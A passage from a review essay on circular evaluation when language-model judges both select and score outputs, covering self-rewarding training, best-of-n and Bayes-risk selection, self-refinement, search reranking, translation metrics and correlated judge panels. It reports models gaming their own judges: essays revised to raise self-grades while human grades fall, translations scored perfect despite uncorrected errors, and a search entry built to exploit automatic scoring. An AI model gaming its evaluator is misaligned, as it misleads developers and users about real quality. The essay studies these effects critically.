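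A smaller test comes closer to self-selection. Each of five models used the judge trained on that model's self-grades, and all five improved on 200 AlpacaEval prompts.

### Choosing the answer that agrees with the others

A judge without a reference answer has to rely on its own idea of a good reply. Minimum Bayes risk selection, a method from machine translation, uses the other candidates as substitute references. Wu and colleagues applied it to open-ended requests. For n candidates y<sub>1</sub>, …, y<sub>n</sub>, the score of candidate y<sub>i</sub> is

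score(y<sub>i</sub>) = (1/(n − 1)) · Σ<sub>j≠i</sub> u(y<sub>i</sub>, y<sub>j</sub>)

where u(y<sub>i</sub>, y<sub>j</sub>) is the judge's grade for y<sub>i</sub> when it sees y<sub>j</sub> as the reference. The method returns the candidate with the highest average. With 30 candidates it needs 30 × 29 = 870 judgments, against 30 for individual grading.

The winner is the answer that agrees best with the rest. If three of the four replies to the tenant recommend a written complaint and the fourth recommends withholding rent, the fourth gets low grades with the other three as references, and it loses. This protects against isolated mistakes, but if three replies give the same wrong notice period, the method favors the replies with that error.

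The method was also tested with Prometheus as the judge, in the same set-up as the earlier pick-the-longest comparison. It raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 3.6 points over greedy decoding, about twice the gain from best-of-n. On MT-Bench it gained 0.28 points out of 10. Prometheus is not from OpenAI, but Wu and colleagues list it among small judges trained on stronger models' written evaluations, so it may have learned some of those models' preferences.

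Two comparisons show how much of such a gain can arise without a model judge. Replacing the judge with ROUGE, which only counts words shared by two texts, still gave a gain of 1.3 points. ROUGE does not reward a friendly tone or an expert manner, but it does favor typical wording, which may be familiar to a model judge.

The other comparison involves no selection. Wu and colleagues tested eight ways of generating a single answer by drawing each word at random from the more probable ones, using Llama 2 7B and 70B. All eight beat greedy decoding, by 0.4 to 1.5 points, while best-of-n beat it by 2.1 points for the same two models. Greedy decoding thus seems to be a weak baseline, and part of the gain credited to selection may come from sampling. It would be fairer to compare the selected answer with one chosen at random from the same 30 candidates.

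Only one of the tests was strict self-selection. Llama 3 70B chose among its own answers to the MT-Bench questions, and GPT-4o graded the choices. Llama scored 8.29 with greedy decoding, 8.35 when it chose by grading each answer individually, and 8.52 when it used the other answers as references. With 80 questions, the 0.06 gain from individual grading is indistinguishable from zero.

The researchers also tried training with three rounds of DPO. They drew 12 answers per prompt and paired the best with the worst by Prometheus's grades. A 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model's length-controlled win rate rose from 8.2% to 15.3% with minimum Bayes risk selection and to 12.8% with best-of-n.

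Four volunteers then compared answers to AlpacaEval prompts, in random order, with one person judging each pair. The counts were calculated from the published percentages and the total of 60 pairs.

| Comparison | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum Bayes risk selection vs. greedy decoding (Llama 2 70B) | 18 | 32 | 10 |
| Best-of-n vs. greedy decoding (Llama 2 70B) | 13 | 36 | 11 |
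| Trained on minimum Bayes risk choices vs. untrained (13B) | 28 | 26 | 6 |
| Trained on best-of-n choices vs. untrained (13B) | 20 | 33 | 7 |

Here "untrained" means before the DPO rounds. The volunteers clearly preferred both trained models. The results for selection without training were inconclusive, because 18 wins to 10 would occur by chance fairly often and 13 to 11 is no evidence of a difference. In these two comparisons the volunteers most often saw no difference, even though GPT-4o's verdicts showed a gain of 2 to 3 points for the same model.

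The trained models also provide a better test of the argument about weak judges, because training can turn a slight preference into a consistent habit. Training on minimum Bayes risk choices made the answers longer in every round, so length may have helped with both the volunteers and GPT-4o. Training on best-of-n choices made the answers only slightly longer, and people still preferred the result by 20 to 7.

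### Judges rewarded for consistency

Newer methods use no human-ranked examples and rely instead on the model's consistency with itself. In *SERL*, Ou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3 8B write four answers to each prompt and compare every pair four times, twice in each order. An answer's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. A comparison counts only if the two answers differ in length by less than about 20%, and a shorter winner gets extra credit. The model also earns +1 as a judge for a verdict that matches the overall ranking and −1 for one that contradicts it.

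The overall ranking comes from the model's own verdicts, so the second reward measures consistency, not accuracy. It can reduce the selector's noise e<sub>s</sub> in the earlier formula but not its bias b<sub>s</sub>, because a judge that always prefers a confident tone is perfectly consistent. Less noise would still make selection more effective, which may be why removing this reward lowered the final length-controlled win rate by 5.4 points.

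With both rewards, the length-corrected win rate rose from 52.4% to 59.9%. The plain win rate rose more, from 55.1% to 69.9%, although the answers became slightly shorter on average. The reason for the difference between the two increases is unclear, but the answers are still about 1,000 characters longer on average than the baseline's, which makes the length correction less reliable.

With GPT-4o as the judge, the trained model had a win rate against the original of 62.8% on news summaries and 61.5% on stories. Its summaries were 12% longer than the original's and its stories 21% longer, and the win rates aren't corrected for length. Ou and colleagues repeated the summary comparison with GPT-4 Turbo to check the evaluator and found a similar distribution of verdicts. Both judges come from OpenAI, so their agreement can't rule out a shared preference. The main text reports no human ratings.

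One of the paper's comparisons suggests how far GPT-4o's judgments can depart from the human-written reference summaries. The researchers trained another copy of the model to write summaries that overlap with those references. Its summaries were about a fifth as long as SERL's, and GPT-4o gave SERL a 99.2% win rate against them. Ou and colleagues attribute this to poor human summaries or to the model exploiting the overlap score. Either explanation could be right, but a reader who wanted a short summary might well disagree with GPT-4o.

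Ou and colleagues also reran the two 2024 methods on Qwen3 8B without the human-ranked seed data. Self-rewarding training ended at 51.3%, just below the starting model, and meta-rewarding training at 54.7%. Ou and colleagues developed a competing method, but their results raise the possibility that the original gains depended on the human rankings used to train the first judge, or on a weaker starting model with more to learn about presentation.

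The most recent method, from July 2026, trains a model on the test prompts themselves, without their answers. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SERPO*, use two frozen copies of the starting model. One writes a list of criteria for each prompt, and the other estimates the probability that an answer meets each criterion. The procedure then repeats four steps:

1. The model being trained writes several answers, and the current criteria score them.
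2. The three answers with the most clearly separated scores go into archives labeled good, normal and bad.
3. At intervals, the criteria writer proposes new criteria that would explain the differences between the archives. A criterion gets more weight if its scores vary widely and follow the order good, normal, bad. Criteria that repeatedly rank near the bottom on this measure drop out.
4. The remaining criteria score the answers again, and the model trains on the result.

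This loop can entrench an early mistake. Suppose the first criteria for the tenant's request favor a confident tone, and the confident replies give the wrong notice period. Those replies enter the good archive. A new criterion that checks the notice period would then rank the good archive below the bad one, so it would get almost no weight and might be deleted, even though it is the only criterion that could correct the mistake.

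SERPO's evaluation is stronger than its training signal. Its main benchmarks, HealthBench for medical questions and ResearchQA for research questions, have official criteria that the method never uses. A grader hidden from the training process scored fresh answers to the same prompts, and the gains reached 20.6 points on HealthBench and 20.3 on ResearchQA. Criteria fixed in advance leave less room for shared preferences to affect the scores than an open question about which answer is better, but they still leave some, since a longer answer has more chances to satisfy a list of criteria.

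These gains also concern the prompts used for training. Across six benchmarks, including those two, the average gain was at most 8.1 points, so the average gain on the other four was smaller. Those four include MedQA and GPQA-Diamond, which have answer keys.

SERPO's judge is frozen, so it can't drift toward higher grades as the meta-rewarding judge did. Other methods from 2026 lack that protection. Wang and colleagues describe EvoRubric, in which one model fills all the roles, and DynamicRubric, which trains the evaluator alongside the model that writes the answers.

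### The evaluation designs compared

In the table, "LC" marks a length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

| Paper | Selector | Evaluator | Relation between them | Reported gain | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Llama 2 70B grading its own answers, with Claude 2 choosing when to stop | GPT-4 | Different developers; Claude 2 used the evaluator's prompt | 9.9% → 20.4% (plain win rate) | Three authors judged 50 prompts |
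| *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* | Llama 3 8B grading its own answers | GPT-4 | Different developers | 22.9% → 39.4% (LC) | Human rankings of other answers, used to test the judge |
| Ye and Ng | Llama 2 13B trained on Vicuna's self-grades | GPT-4 | GPT-4 wrote the reference answers and the scores used for tuning | 12.0% → 15.9% (plain win rate) | None independent of GPT-4 |
| Wu and colleagues | Prometheus 2 7B | GPT-4o | Prometheus learned from stronger models' evaluations | +3.6 points on average (LC) | Volunteers judged 60 pairs per comparison |
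| Wu and colleagues, self-selection test | Llama 3 70B using its other answers as references | GPT-4o | Different developers | 8.29 → 8.52 out of 10 (MT-Bench) | None for this test |
| Ou and colleagues | Qwen3 8B comparing its own answers | AlpacaEval's judge; GPT-4o for summaries and stories | Different developers | 52.4% → 59.9% (LC) | GPT-4 Turbo, for summaries |
| Wang and colleagues | Frozen copy of the starting Qwen model | Hidden grader | Training never uses the official criteria | Up to +20.6 points (HealthBench) | Four further benchmarks, two with answer keys |

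## Do the gains survive when people or fixed rules do the scoring?

Some gains survive, but they are usually smaller than the model judge's scores suggest. When people or fixed rules did the scoring, answers chosen or revised using a model judge were better on some tasks, no better on others, and sometimes worse than the answers they replaced. People or a program scored at least some of the results in every study below, but only some of the studies had a model choose among its own answers.

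### Training on people's verdicts and on GPT-4's

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, trained one small model on verdicts from three sources. The model was Meta's LLaMA 7B, which they had already fine-tuned to follow instructions. They collected verdicts on pairs of its answers from:

- crowdworkers
- a single GPT-4 prompt
- a pool of 13 combinations of model and prompt, with a quarter of the verdicts flipped at random to imitate human inconsistency

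The researchers trained a reward model on each set of verdicts. They then pushed the answers toward higher reward in three ways: best-of-n selection with up to 1,024 candidates, fine-tuning on the best-of-n choices, and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. Each source also scored the models trained on its own verdicts by comparing their answers with an older OpenAI model's.

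When people or the pool did the scoring, the win rate rose with the reward up to a point and then fell, a pattern known as over-optimization. The win rate did not fall when the single GPT-4 prompt did the scoring. GPT-4's scores also made best-of-1,024 look much better than PPO, but with human verdicts throughout, PPO won 55.1% of comparisons and best-of-1,024 won 50.7%. Checking GPT-4 against people beforehand would not have revealed the problem, because it agreed with the majority of three people 65% of the time, about as often as another person did (66%).

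Over-optimization occurs because a reward model copies its source's preferences imperfectly. Heavy selection favors answers that the reward model overrates, and the source then marks those answers down. GPT-4 was much more consistent than the crowdworkers. The average error of a single verdict against a majority of three was 0.10 for GPT-4 and 0.35 for people. Dubois and colleagues suggest that inconsistent verdicts produce a less accurate reward model, which leaves more overrated answers for selection to favor. Flipping verdicts at random seemed to be enough to bring the decline back, which supports this explanation.

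GPT-4's score could therefore fall only if the reward model departed from GPT-4's preferences. If the answers had become worse for people by following those preferences too closely, GPT-4's score would have risen. In the earlier notation, the biases b<sub>s</sub> and b<sub>t</sub> were nearly identical.

Human scoring has a similar weakness when people also supply the training verdicts. The crowdworkers preferred longer answers, and best-of-16 selection raised the average length from 278 to 570 characters. If careful users would not want the extra text, the crowdworkers' win rates also overstate the gain from selection.

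People also scored models trained on the other two sources, which is a better test of whether the gains were real:

| Source of the training verdicts | Method | Win rate as judged by people |
|---|---|---|
| People | PPO | 55% |
| People | Best-of-16 | 51% |
| Single GPT-4 prompt | PPO | 50% |
| None (the starting model) | – | 44% |
| Pool of 13 | PPO | 43% |

Training on GPT-4's verdicts raised the win rate by 6 points when people did the scoring. With 805 test instructions, the standard error of a difference between two win rates is about 2.4 points, so this gain is probably real. Training on the pool's verdicts raised the PPO model's win rate from 36.7% to 46.8% when the pool did the scoring, without the random flips, but changed it by about −1 point when people did.

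GPT-4's verdicts were therefore useful for training, even though its scores were a poor guide to when training should stop. The human result covers only one GPT-4-trained model at one point in training, so people might still have seen a decline later. It also comes from a strong judge used to train a much weaker model, an easier case than a model judging itself.

### Repeated revision of essays

In self-refinement, a model criticizes its own answer, rewrites it and repeats the process. This can tailor the answer to the judge more than best-of-n does, because each rewrite uses the judge's criticism.

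Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, tested this on 23 college application essays written by people. The same model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, served as both judge and author. In each of five rounds, the judge graded the essay from 1 to 10 against a written rubric and suggested changes, and the author then rewrote it.

Twenty-three freelance raters who had a humanities degree or taught a humanities subject graded the essays against the same rubric the models had used. Three raters graded each essay, and no rater saw two versions from the same series of revisions.

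GPT-3.5 and the human raters gave the original essays similar grades. GPT-3.5's grades then rose and leveled off, while the human grades fell in the last round. The human raters saw continued improvement only in grammar and punctuation. In depth, detail and style, they saw the improvement stop or reverse after one revision.

One published series of GPT-3.5 revisions shows how small the rewarded changes could be. The original essay, about a student leading a school speaking team, averaged 5.8 across five rubric grades. The first revision mostly replaced phrases with synonyms and averaged 7.6. The second reworded the opening and added two closing sentences about leadership, in line with the judge's request for deeper reflection, and averaged 8.6. GPT-3.5 then returned the essay unchanged, and the average fell by 0.6 points to 8.0, which shows that these grades also contain a lot of noise.

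Pan and colleagues then had the same model grade each version without the earlier conversation, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. They also varied how many previous rounds the judge and the author could see. When both saw the same number, the judge's scores were clearly higher than people's, and the gap was larger with three shared rounds than with one. When the two saw different numbers, the gap was no longer statistically significant, but with 23 essays per condition, the test could have missed a moderate gap.

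Much of GPT-3.5's score inflation therefore seems to have come from the shared conversation, and less from a fixed scoring bias across essays. This is mildly reassuring about the published gains from self-selection, because their evaluators normally see only the finished answers. GPT-4 also overrated its revisions by less than GPT-3.5 did, and the human grades for later versions of its essays were rising.

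### Keeping a revision only when its own score rises

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, studied a procedure closer to self-selection. The model revised its answer up to ten times and kept a revision only if it scored the new version higher than the old one. They defined self-bias as the average difference between the model's score and the true score:

Bias = (1/n) · Σ<sub>i</sub> (model's score for answer i − true score for answer i)

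They tested six models on translation, on writing text that includes a set of required words, and on mathematics. The translation scoring deducted 1 point for each minor error and 5 for each major one, up to 25. A graduate student marked 100 of each model's Yoruba-to-English translations, 50 from before the first revision and 50 from after the tenth.

| Model | Self-bias before revision | Self-bias after ten rounds |
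|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 |

The human marks showed no measurable improvement for any of the three, so the rise of about 6.5 points in GPT-4's own score may not reflect a real gain. The exact figures are uncertain because only one rater marked only 50 translations. But an automatic comparison with reference translations, on 100 sentences from each of four languages, also showed no improvement for GPT-4 or Gemini.

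In one example, the source sentence was about four-month-old mice. GPT-4 translated this as four rats, and both GPT-4 and the human rater gave the translation −11. After two revisions, GPT-4 had changed "At this point" to "Presently" and "added" to "elaborated", but kept the four rats. It now gave the translation 0, a perfect score, while the human score was still −11.

Part of the growing bias could come from using the same noisy scores to select translations and to evaluate them. Scoring the final translations again would remove that part. Xu and colleagues also report that refinement made the text more fluent and easier to understand, which some readers would value even when the errors remain.

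The result was better on the task with required words, where each text had to include all of about 30 given words and a program checked for exact matches. About 2% of GPT-3.5's first attempts included every word. By the fifth round about 20% did, and progress then stopped. GPT-3.5's own scores rose much faster, so the real share of the gain was clearly positive but below 1.

A model can find a missing word by rereading the list, but it can't easily detect a mistranslation if it hasn't learned the correct meaning. The tenant's chatbot might therefore add a missing request for a repair date when it revises, but leave the wrong notice period in place.

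### Choosing answers to instructions that a program can check

IFEval is a benchmark of 541 prompts whose requirements a program can check, such as length limits or required keywords. Zhou and colleagues used it alongside AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 Turbo does the scoring. On both benchmarks, four models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families wrote the answers, and nine judge models chose among ten answers by comparing every pair. The table averages the published results over all nine judges and four writers.

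| Answer returned | AlpacaEval win rate (scored by GPT-4 Turbo) | IFEval prompts fully satisfied (scored by a program) |
|---|---|---|
| Random pick from the ten | 38.4% | 78.0% |
| Greedy answer | 36.9% | 80.2% |
| Judge's choice | 46.9% | 79.5% |
| Best available choice | 63.8% | 90.6% |

The responses the judges picked scored 8.5 points higher than random picks on AlpacaEval and 1.5 points higher on IFEval, which is a third of the possible gain on AlpacaEval and about an eighth on IFEval. Compared with greedy decoding, they scored 10 points higher on AlpacaEval and 0.7 lower on IFEval. Even the picks of SFR-Judge 70B, the judge with the best IFEval results, beat greedy decoding by only 1.1 points on IFEval, compared with about 12 on AlpacaEval.

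This pattern could arise because the judges share GPT-4 Turbo's preferences, or because language models are better at recognizing a helpful explanation than at counting words or checking capital letters. The comparison therefore cannot show how much of the AlpacaEval gain is bias. It does show that a model-scored gain in one kind of instruction following cannot be taken as evidence of a gain in another kind that a program can verify.

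The same experiment includes a case of strict self-selection, in which Llama 3.1 8B chose among its own ten answers. Its choices had a win rate of 32.0% on AlpacaEval, compared with 26.8% for a random pick. Length explains little of the gain, because the length-controlled rate also rose, from 25.1% to 29.5%.

On IFEval, Llama's choices satisfied 69.9% of prompts, compared with 67.8% for a random pick and 72.8% for the greedy answer. Sampling varied answers lowered the score by 5 points, and self-selection recovered only 2 of them. Llama's judgment may have helped, although a difference of 2 points on 541 prompts could be chance. A user who cared about the requirements would still have done better with the greedy answer.

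When Llama judged with the five-point grading instructions from the original self-rewarding experiment, its choices satisfied 69.3% of the IFEval prompts, still below greedy decoding.

Judges' written criticism did not help much either. Zhou and colleagues let the answering model revise up to nine times on a judge's comments, then had the judge choose among the versions. On average, none of the judges tested improved on both greedy decoding and ordinary selection. The losses were largest on instruction following, at up to 10%. The researchers read more than 100 cases and found two main faults. Some judges praised an answer with a real mistake because it was easy to follow. Others demanded small style changes to a correct answer, which sometimes led the model to replace it with a wrong one.

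### Acting on feedback from a poorly informed judge

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, October 2026) measured more directly what a judge's criticism adds. Models revised 1,080 responses to IFEval prompts, with 1,664 requirements in total, and a program checked every requirement before and after the revision. The original responses met 84% of them.

| What the model received before revising | Requirements met afterward |
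|---|---|
| A report from a judge that saw only the response | 70% |
| An instruction to revise, with no report | 87% |
| A report from a judge that also saw the user's instruction | 88% |
| The program's exact list of unmet requirements | 90% |

With a report from the judge without the instruction, the model fixed 90 unmet requirements but broke 331 that it had previously met. With no report, it fixed 98 and broke 56. Of the 331 broken requirements, the judge had wrongly flagged 185 as unmet, and the model broke the other 146 while editing something else. If the same judge had scored the revisions, it might have counted many of those 185 changes as repairs.

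The damage grew with each round. In a subset of 300 responses, the share of requirements met fell from 85.1% to 73.1% after one round, 70.6% after two and 68.3% after three.

A judge that sees only the response is an extreme case, because evaluators of chatbot answers usually see the user's request too. Kumar and colleagues therefore tested a judge that saw the request with the checkable requirements removed, as if a developer had put them in separate instructions. Revising responses using this judge's feedback lowered the share of these requirements met by 8.0 points, while revising the same responses without feedback raised it by 5.9 points.

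These results are about feedback, and a selector that cannot rewrite an answer cannot damage it in this way. But the control, a bare instruction to revise without a report, matters for any claim about self-improvement. It raised the share met by 2.5 points, while a fully informed judge raised it by 3.8. Without the control, the whole 3.8-point gain would have seemed to come from the judge. A different judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, produced a gain of 7.1 points on the smaller subset when fully informed, compared with 5.9 for the bare instruction.

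Whether a bare instruction to revise helps also depends on the task. On school mathematics problems, it lowered the share of correct solutions from 88% to 69%. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model can reread a list of requirements but has nothing new to check a finished calculation against. This explanation is consistent with the difference between the required-words and translation tasks in Xu and colleagues' experiments.

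### When the same judge ranks and scores search results

The clearest controlled case of circular scoring comes from document search. In the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of tests, research teams submit search systems and assessors grade the results. One of its 2024 tests used both human assessors and a tool called Umbrela to grade passages. Umbrela prompts a language model to rate how relevant a passage is to a query.

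Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, reordered each of the 75 submitted systems' result lists by Umbrela's ratings. They then scored the reordered lists twice, once with the human grades and once with the same Umbrela ratings. The score was NDCG, which gives more weight to the top of a list and equals 1 when the list is in the best possible order according to the grades used.

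Reordering consistently improved the systems' human scores, so using the judge brought a real gain. But the judge's scores greatly overstated how good the lists had become. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 with Umbrela's ratings and only 0.68 to 0.72 with the human grades.

Some of that gap would exist without any shared bias. People disagree about relevance, so lists reordered by a second careful person would probably also have scored below 1 under the first person's grades. The near-perfect Umbrela scores follow almost automatically from the design, because Clarke and Dietz scored the lists with the same ratings that had set their order, as in the first row of the earlier worked example. Fresh ratings from Umbrela would have shown how much of the inflation came from lasting bias.

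The judge also became worse at telling which system was better. Clarke and Dietz measured this with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of systems and −1 when they disagree on every pair. Among the top 60 systems, τ between the human and Umbrela rankings was 0.85 for the original lists and 0.63 for the reordered ones. The share of pairs on which they disagreed rose from 8% to 18%.

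Among the top five reordered systems, τ was −0.40, so the two rankings disagreed on seven of the ten pairs. This is weaker evidence than it looks. Two unrelated rankings of five systems would disagree on at least seven pairs about 24% of the time. Only 27 queries had human grades, so the human ranking of such similar systems is uncertain. Among the top 20, the rankings already agreed poorly before the reordering, and τ fell only from 0.51 to 0.44.

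The drop among the top 60 is more convincing, but it could have causes other than shared bias. Putting every list through the same reordering step makes the systems more alike, and similar systems are harder to rank consistently. Umbrela's scores were also bunched near the maximum, where tiny differences decide the order.

### Is a judge just another selector?

Clarke and Dietz argue that a model judge does the same thing as a model that reorders search results, since both predict how relevant a passage is to a query. They quote the search researcher Ian Soboroff: "Retrieval and evaluation are the same problem." If the rules let teams use any automatic method, a team can run the evaluator inside its own system and get a nearly perfect score. The score then can't be used to tell that system from a better one.

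One of their team's entries to the 2024 test was a deliberate attempt to exploit the automatic scoring. It combined the results of 15 search methods and ordered them with GPT-4o's relevance judgments. It came fifth under Umbrela but 28th under the human assessors, even though the team had used a different prompt from Umbrela's. Another entry, which only reordered the organizers' baseline with a model judge, did improve under the human assessors, rising from ninth place to fourth.

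The same argument applies to best-of-n selection. In the AlpacaEval experiment by Zhou and colleagues, the best available choice is the answer that GPT-4 Turbo scored highest. A developer who selected answers by those scores and then reported the same scores as the evaluation would raise the average win rate from 38.4% to 63.8%. This 25-point increase would be three times the gain from selecting with the nine judges, and the score would not measure how much of it users would notice.

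Clarke and Dietz conclude that only people can supply the final standard for usefulness. This follows if quality is defined as what careful users would judge it to be, but it does not make every automatic evaluator circular, because an evaluator can use information the selector lacks, such as the list of required words, a reference answer or an expert's checklist. The tenant's chatbot could run any general-purpose judge on its four replies before answering, but it could not use a housing lawyer's notes on the case unless someone had already provided them.

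## Does a different judge, or a panel of judges, remove the circularity?

Using a different judge removes only the circularity that comes from biases the new judge does not share with the selector. Averaging over a panel makes the score less noisy, but any bias that the whole panel shares with the selector remains. Machine translation is a good place to test the remedy because researchers can check automatic scores against reference translations and human ratings.

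### Metric interference in translation

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, define metric interference as using the same or related metrics to tune a system and to evaluate it. Interference is direct when the system uses a metric to choose among finished translations, as in best-of-n, and indirect when the metric affects the model's training, for example by filtering the training data.

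To measure direct interference, they generated 20 candidate translations of each text with a 7-billion-parameter translation model. They then chose one by the minimum Bayes risk method described earlier, repeating the selection with different translation metrics as the judge. COMET, BLEURT and xCOMET are neural networks trained to predict human ratings, while chrF counts the character sequences that a translation shares with a reference. The table gives results for English to Chinese.

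| Selection by | chrF | COMET | BLEURT | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (greedy decoding) | 43.23 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 87.27 |
| COMET | 39.75 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 87.95 |
| BLEURT | 38.91 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 87.61 |
| chrF | 43.45 | 87.15 | 72.78 | 86.76 |

Each metric's score was highest for the translations it had selected. Selecting with COMET raised the COMET score by 1.16 points and lowered chrF by 3.48. It also raised xCOMET and lowered BLEURT, so a study that selected with COMET would have reported an improvement or a loss depending on which of the other metrics it used for evaluation.

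Pombal and colleagues found the same pattern in Chinese-to-English translation, with two language models as judges. Selecting translations with Prometheus 2 raised the average grade it gave them from 3.54 to 4.06, but COMET fell from 81.58 to 80.78 and chrF from 49.80 to 46.99. When InstructScore, the other judge, made the selection, Prometheus's average grade rose only to 3.66. Using different judges to select and grade therefore removed more than three quarters of the reported gain. But Prometheus's grade still rose by 0.12, even though COMET and chrF both fell.

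Replacing the 7-billion-parameter model with a 70-billion-parameter one, without any selection, moved COMET and chrF in the same direction for more than 70% of individual translations. With COMET selection instead, the share was about 63%, and translations with an unchanged chrF score still gained almost 2 COMET points on average. Selecting with BLEURT distorted COMET scores similarly, but less. COMET and BLEURT scores have a correlation of 0.75, so COMET is still a biased evaluator of BLEURT's choices, though less biased than BLEURT itself.

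Indirect interference was milder. The researchers trained small models on 80,000 examples drawn from a pool of 10 million, either at random or by a metric's scores. Filtering with CometKiwi, a relative of COMET that needs no reference translation, improved scores on every metric, including chrF. The gain over random data is therefore fairly convincing. The best filter is harder to identify, because the model trained on each metric's selection scored highest on that same metric.

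### Human ratings of selected translations

A fall in chrF does not prove that a translation got worse, since a good translation can use different words from the reference. Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) therefore added human ratings in *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*. They used CometKiwi to choose among up to 1,024 translations by Qwen2.5 models of five sizes. Four bilingual annotators then rated 50 English-to-Japanese segments for each model size. The table gives their average ratings out of 100.

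| Model size (billion parameters) | One random translation | Best of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 45.7 | 62.2 |
| 7 | 44.7 | 67.4 |
| 14 | 60.2 | 69.8 |
| 32 | 67.1 | 73.0 |
| 72 | 69.4 | 74.6 |

Human evaluators saw an improvement at every candidate pool size, but across the six well-resourced language pairs, the metrics that count matching text rose only up to about 16 to 32 candidates and then fell slightly. These metrics evidently can fail to reflect a real gain, so the drop in chrF that Pombal and colleagues observed is weak evidence of harm.

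The size of the gains is less certain. The averages are noisy with 50 segments, which may be why the 7-billion-parameter model started below the 3-billion one. Small models can also produce poor translations under random sampling, and part of the gain may come from correcting for this. Greedy decoding would have been a useful second baseline.

In the same study, several different evaluators failed together on translation into Icelandic. Tan and colleagues had far less capable translators for this language, and CometKiwi increasingly selected text that had drifted into Chinese. In one example, its score rose from 0.30 for a single translation to 0.80 for the best of 1,024, which was almost entirely Chinese. The other neural metrics also kept rising with the number of candidates, although none of them had been used for selection. Only the text-matching metrics fell, and they did so for every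 model except the largest. These metrics are crude, but they give Chinese text a low score because it does not match the Icelandic reference.

### Correcting the scores instead of replacing the judge

Pombal and colleagues propose a correction called MINTADJUST, which estimates what COMET would have scored a translation if COMET had not helped to choose it:

1. Score translations from a system that did not use COMET for selection, with both COMET and several other metrics.
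2. Train a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict each COMET score from the other metrics' scores.
3. For the system that did select with COMET, replace its COMET scores with these predictions.

The method needs no human ratings. However, selection with COMET also distorts related metrics, so the inputs in step 3 contain some of the bias. If every metric shares the same weakness, as with Icelandic, the correction will not remove it.

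MINTADJUST was tested on the 2024 competition of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which has human ratings for 11 language pairs. One entry had used COMET to select its translations, and it ranked first in every pair by automatic metrics but not by human ratings. The test measured how closely each metric agreed with human ratings when comparing this entry with other systems. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, COMET scored 0.8277 and MINTADJUST 0.8278, so the correction made practically no difference overall. It helped a little among strong systems, where MINTADJUST scored 0.6846 and COMET 0.6775.

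Switching to a different metric, the usual remedy, did no better. Replacing COMET with xCOMET gave 0.8199, and replacing it with MetricX, another neural metric, gave 0.8219. The choice of input metrics mattered more than the correction, since MINTADJUST reached 0.8512 when it used only metrics that compare a translation with a reference.

The organizers of the 2025 competition used a panel to rank entries provisionally. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) gave equal weight to five scores, two from model judges (GPT-4.1 and Command A) and three from trained metrics. They warned that the ranking might still favor systems that select among candidates, and that some entrants had used the judging method as a training reward.

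The results for Egyptian Arabic show how similar metrics can dominate such a panel. The top entry had the best or joint-best score on all three trained metrics. GPT-4.1 gave it 75.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 84.5, and Command A also scored Gemini higher, but Gemini finished eighth. These scores cannot show whether the trained metrics or the language-model judges were right, and the organizers planned to replace the ranking with one based on human ratings.

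### How many independent judges does a panel contain?

Suppose n judges score the same answer. Each judge's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation r. The average of the n errors then has variance

(1/n²) · [nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²] = (σ²/n) · [1 + (n − 1)r]

The average of m independent judges would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of judges:

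m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The effective number of judges, m, equals n when the correlation r is 0 and falls to 1 when r is 1. As n grows, m approaches 1/r, so at a correlation of 0.4 even a thousand judges are equivalent to no more than 2.5 independent ones.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this correlation for nine judges from seven model families. Most of the tests were natural language inference, in which a judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. The majority label from 100 people counted as correct. On 1,000 items from the main dataset, the average error correlation was 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent judges.

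The majority vote of the nine-judge panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. In Kohli's simulation of independent judges with the same individual error patterns, the majority vote was right about 94% of the time. The nine judges agreed unanimously on 319 items, but were wrong on 9.1% of them.

Choosing judges from different companies did not solve the problem. The three most strongly correlated pairs each combined judges from different families, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the effective number of judges fell to 1.93. Asking the judges to reason step by step also lowered it, to 1.94, while rewording the prompt had little effect.

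Some of the correlation could come from debatable labels. If people split almost evenly on an item, several judges may reasonably choose the minority answer and all be marked wrong. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number of independent judges was still only 2.67. People's errors overlap too, though less. Kohli estimates that ten human raters are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones.

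### Shared errors on free-text answers

Kohli notes that correlations between judges may differ when judging is open-ended rather than a choice among three labels. The study's closest test of open-ended judging used pairs of written answers from RewardBench, where the nine judges were equivalent to 1.99 independent judges.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) used pairs of free-text answers throughout its main experiments. The ten judges were five small open-weight models, each with two styles of prompt. On 1,133 pairs from RewardBench 2, the error correlation was 0.206, which makes the panel equivalent to 10/(1 + 9 × 0.206) = 3.5 independent judges. The panel was equivalent to 3.4 independent judges on UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions, and 2.9 on a collection of safety questions.

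Varying the panel did not eliminate the shared errors:

- Prompt style made no difference on RewardBench 2, where errors were equally correlated within and across styles.
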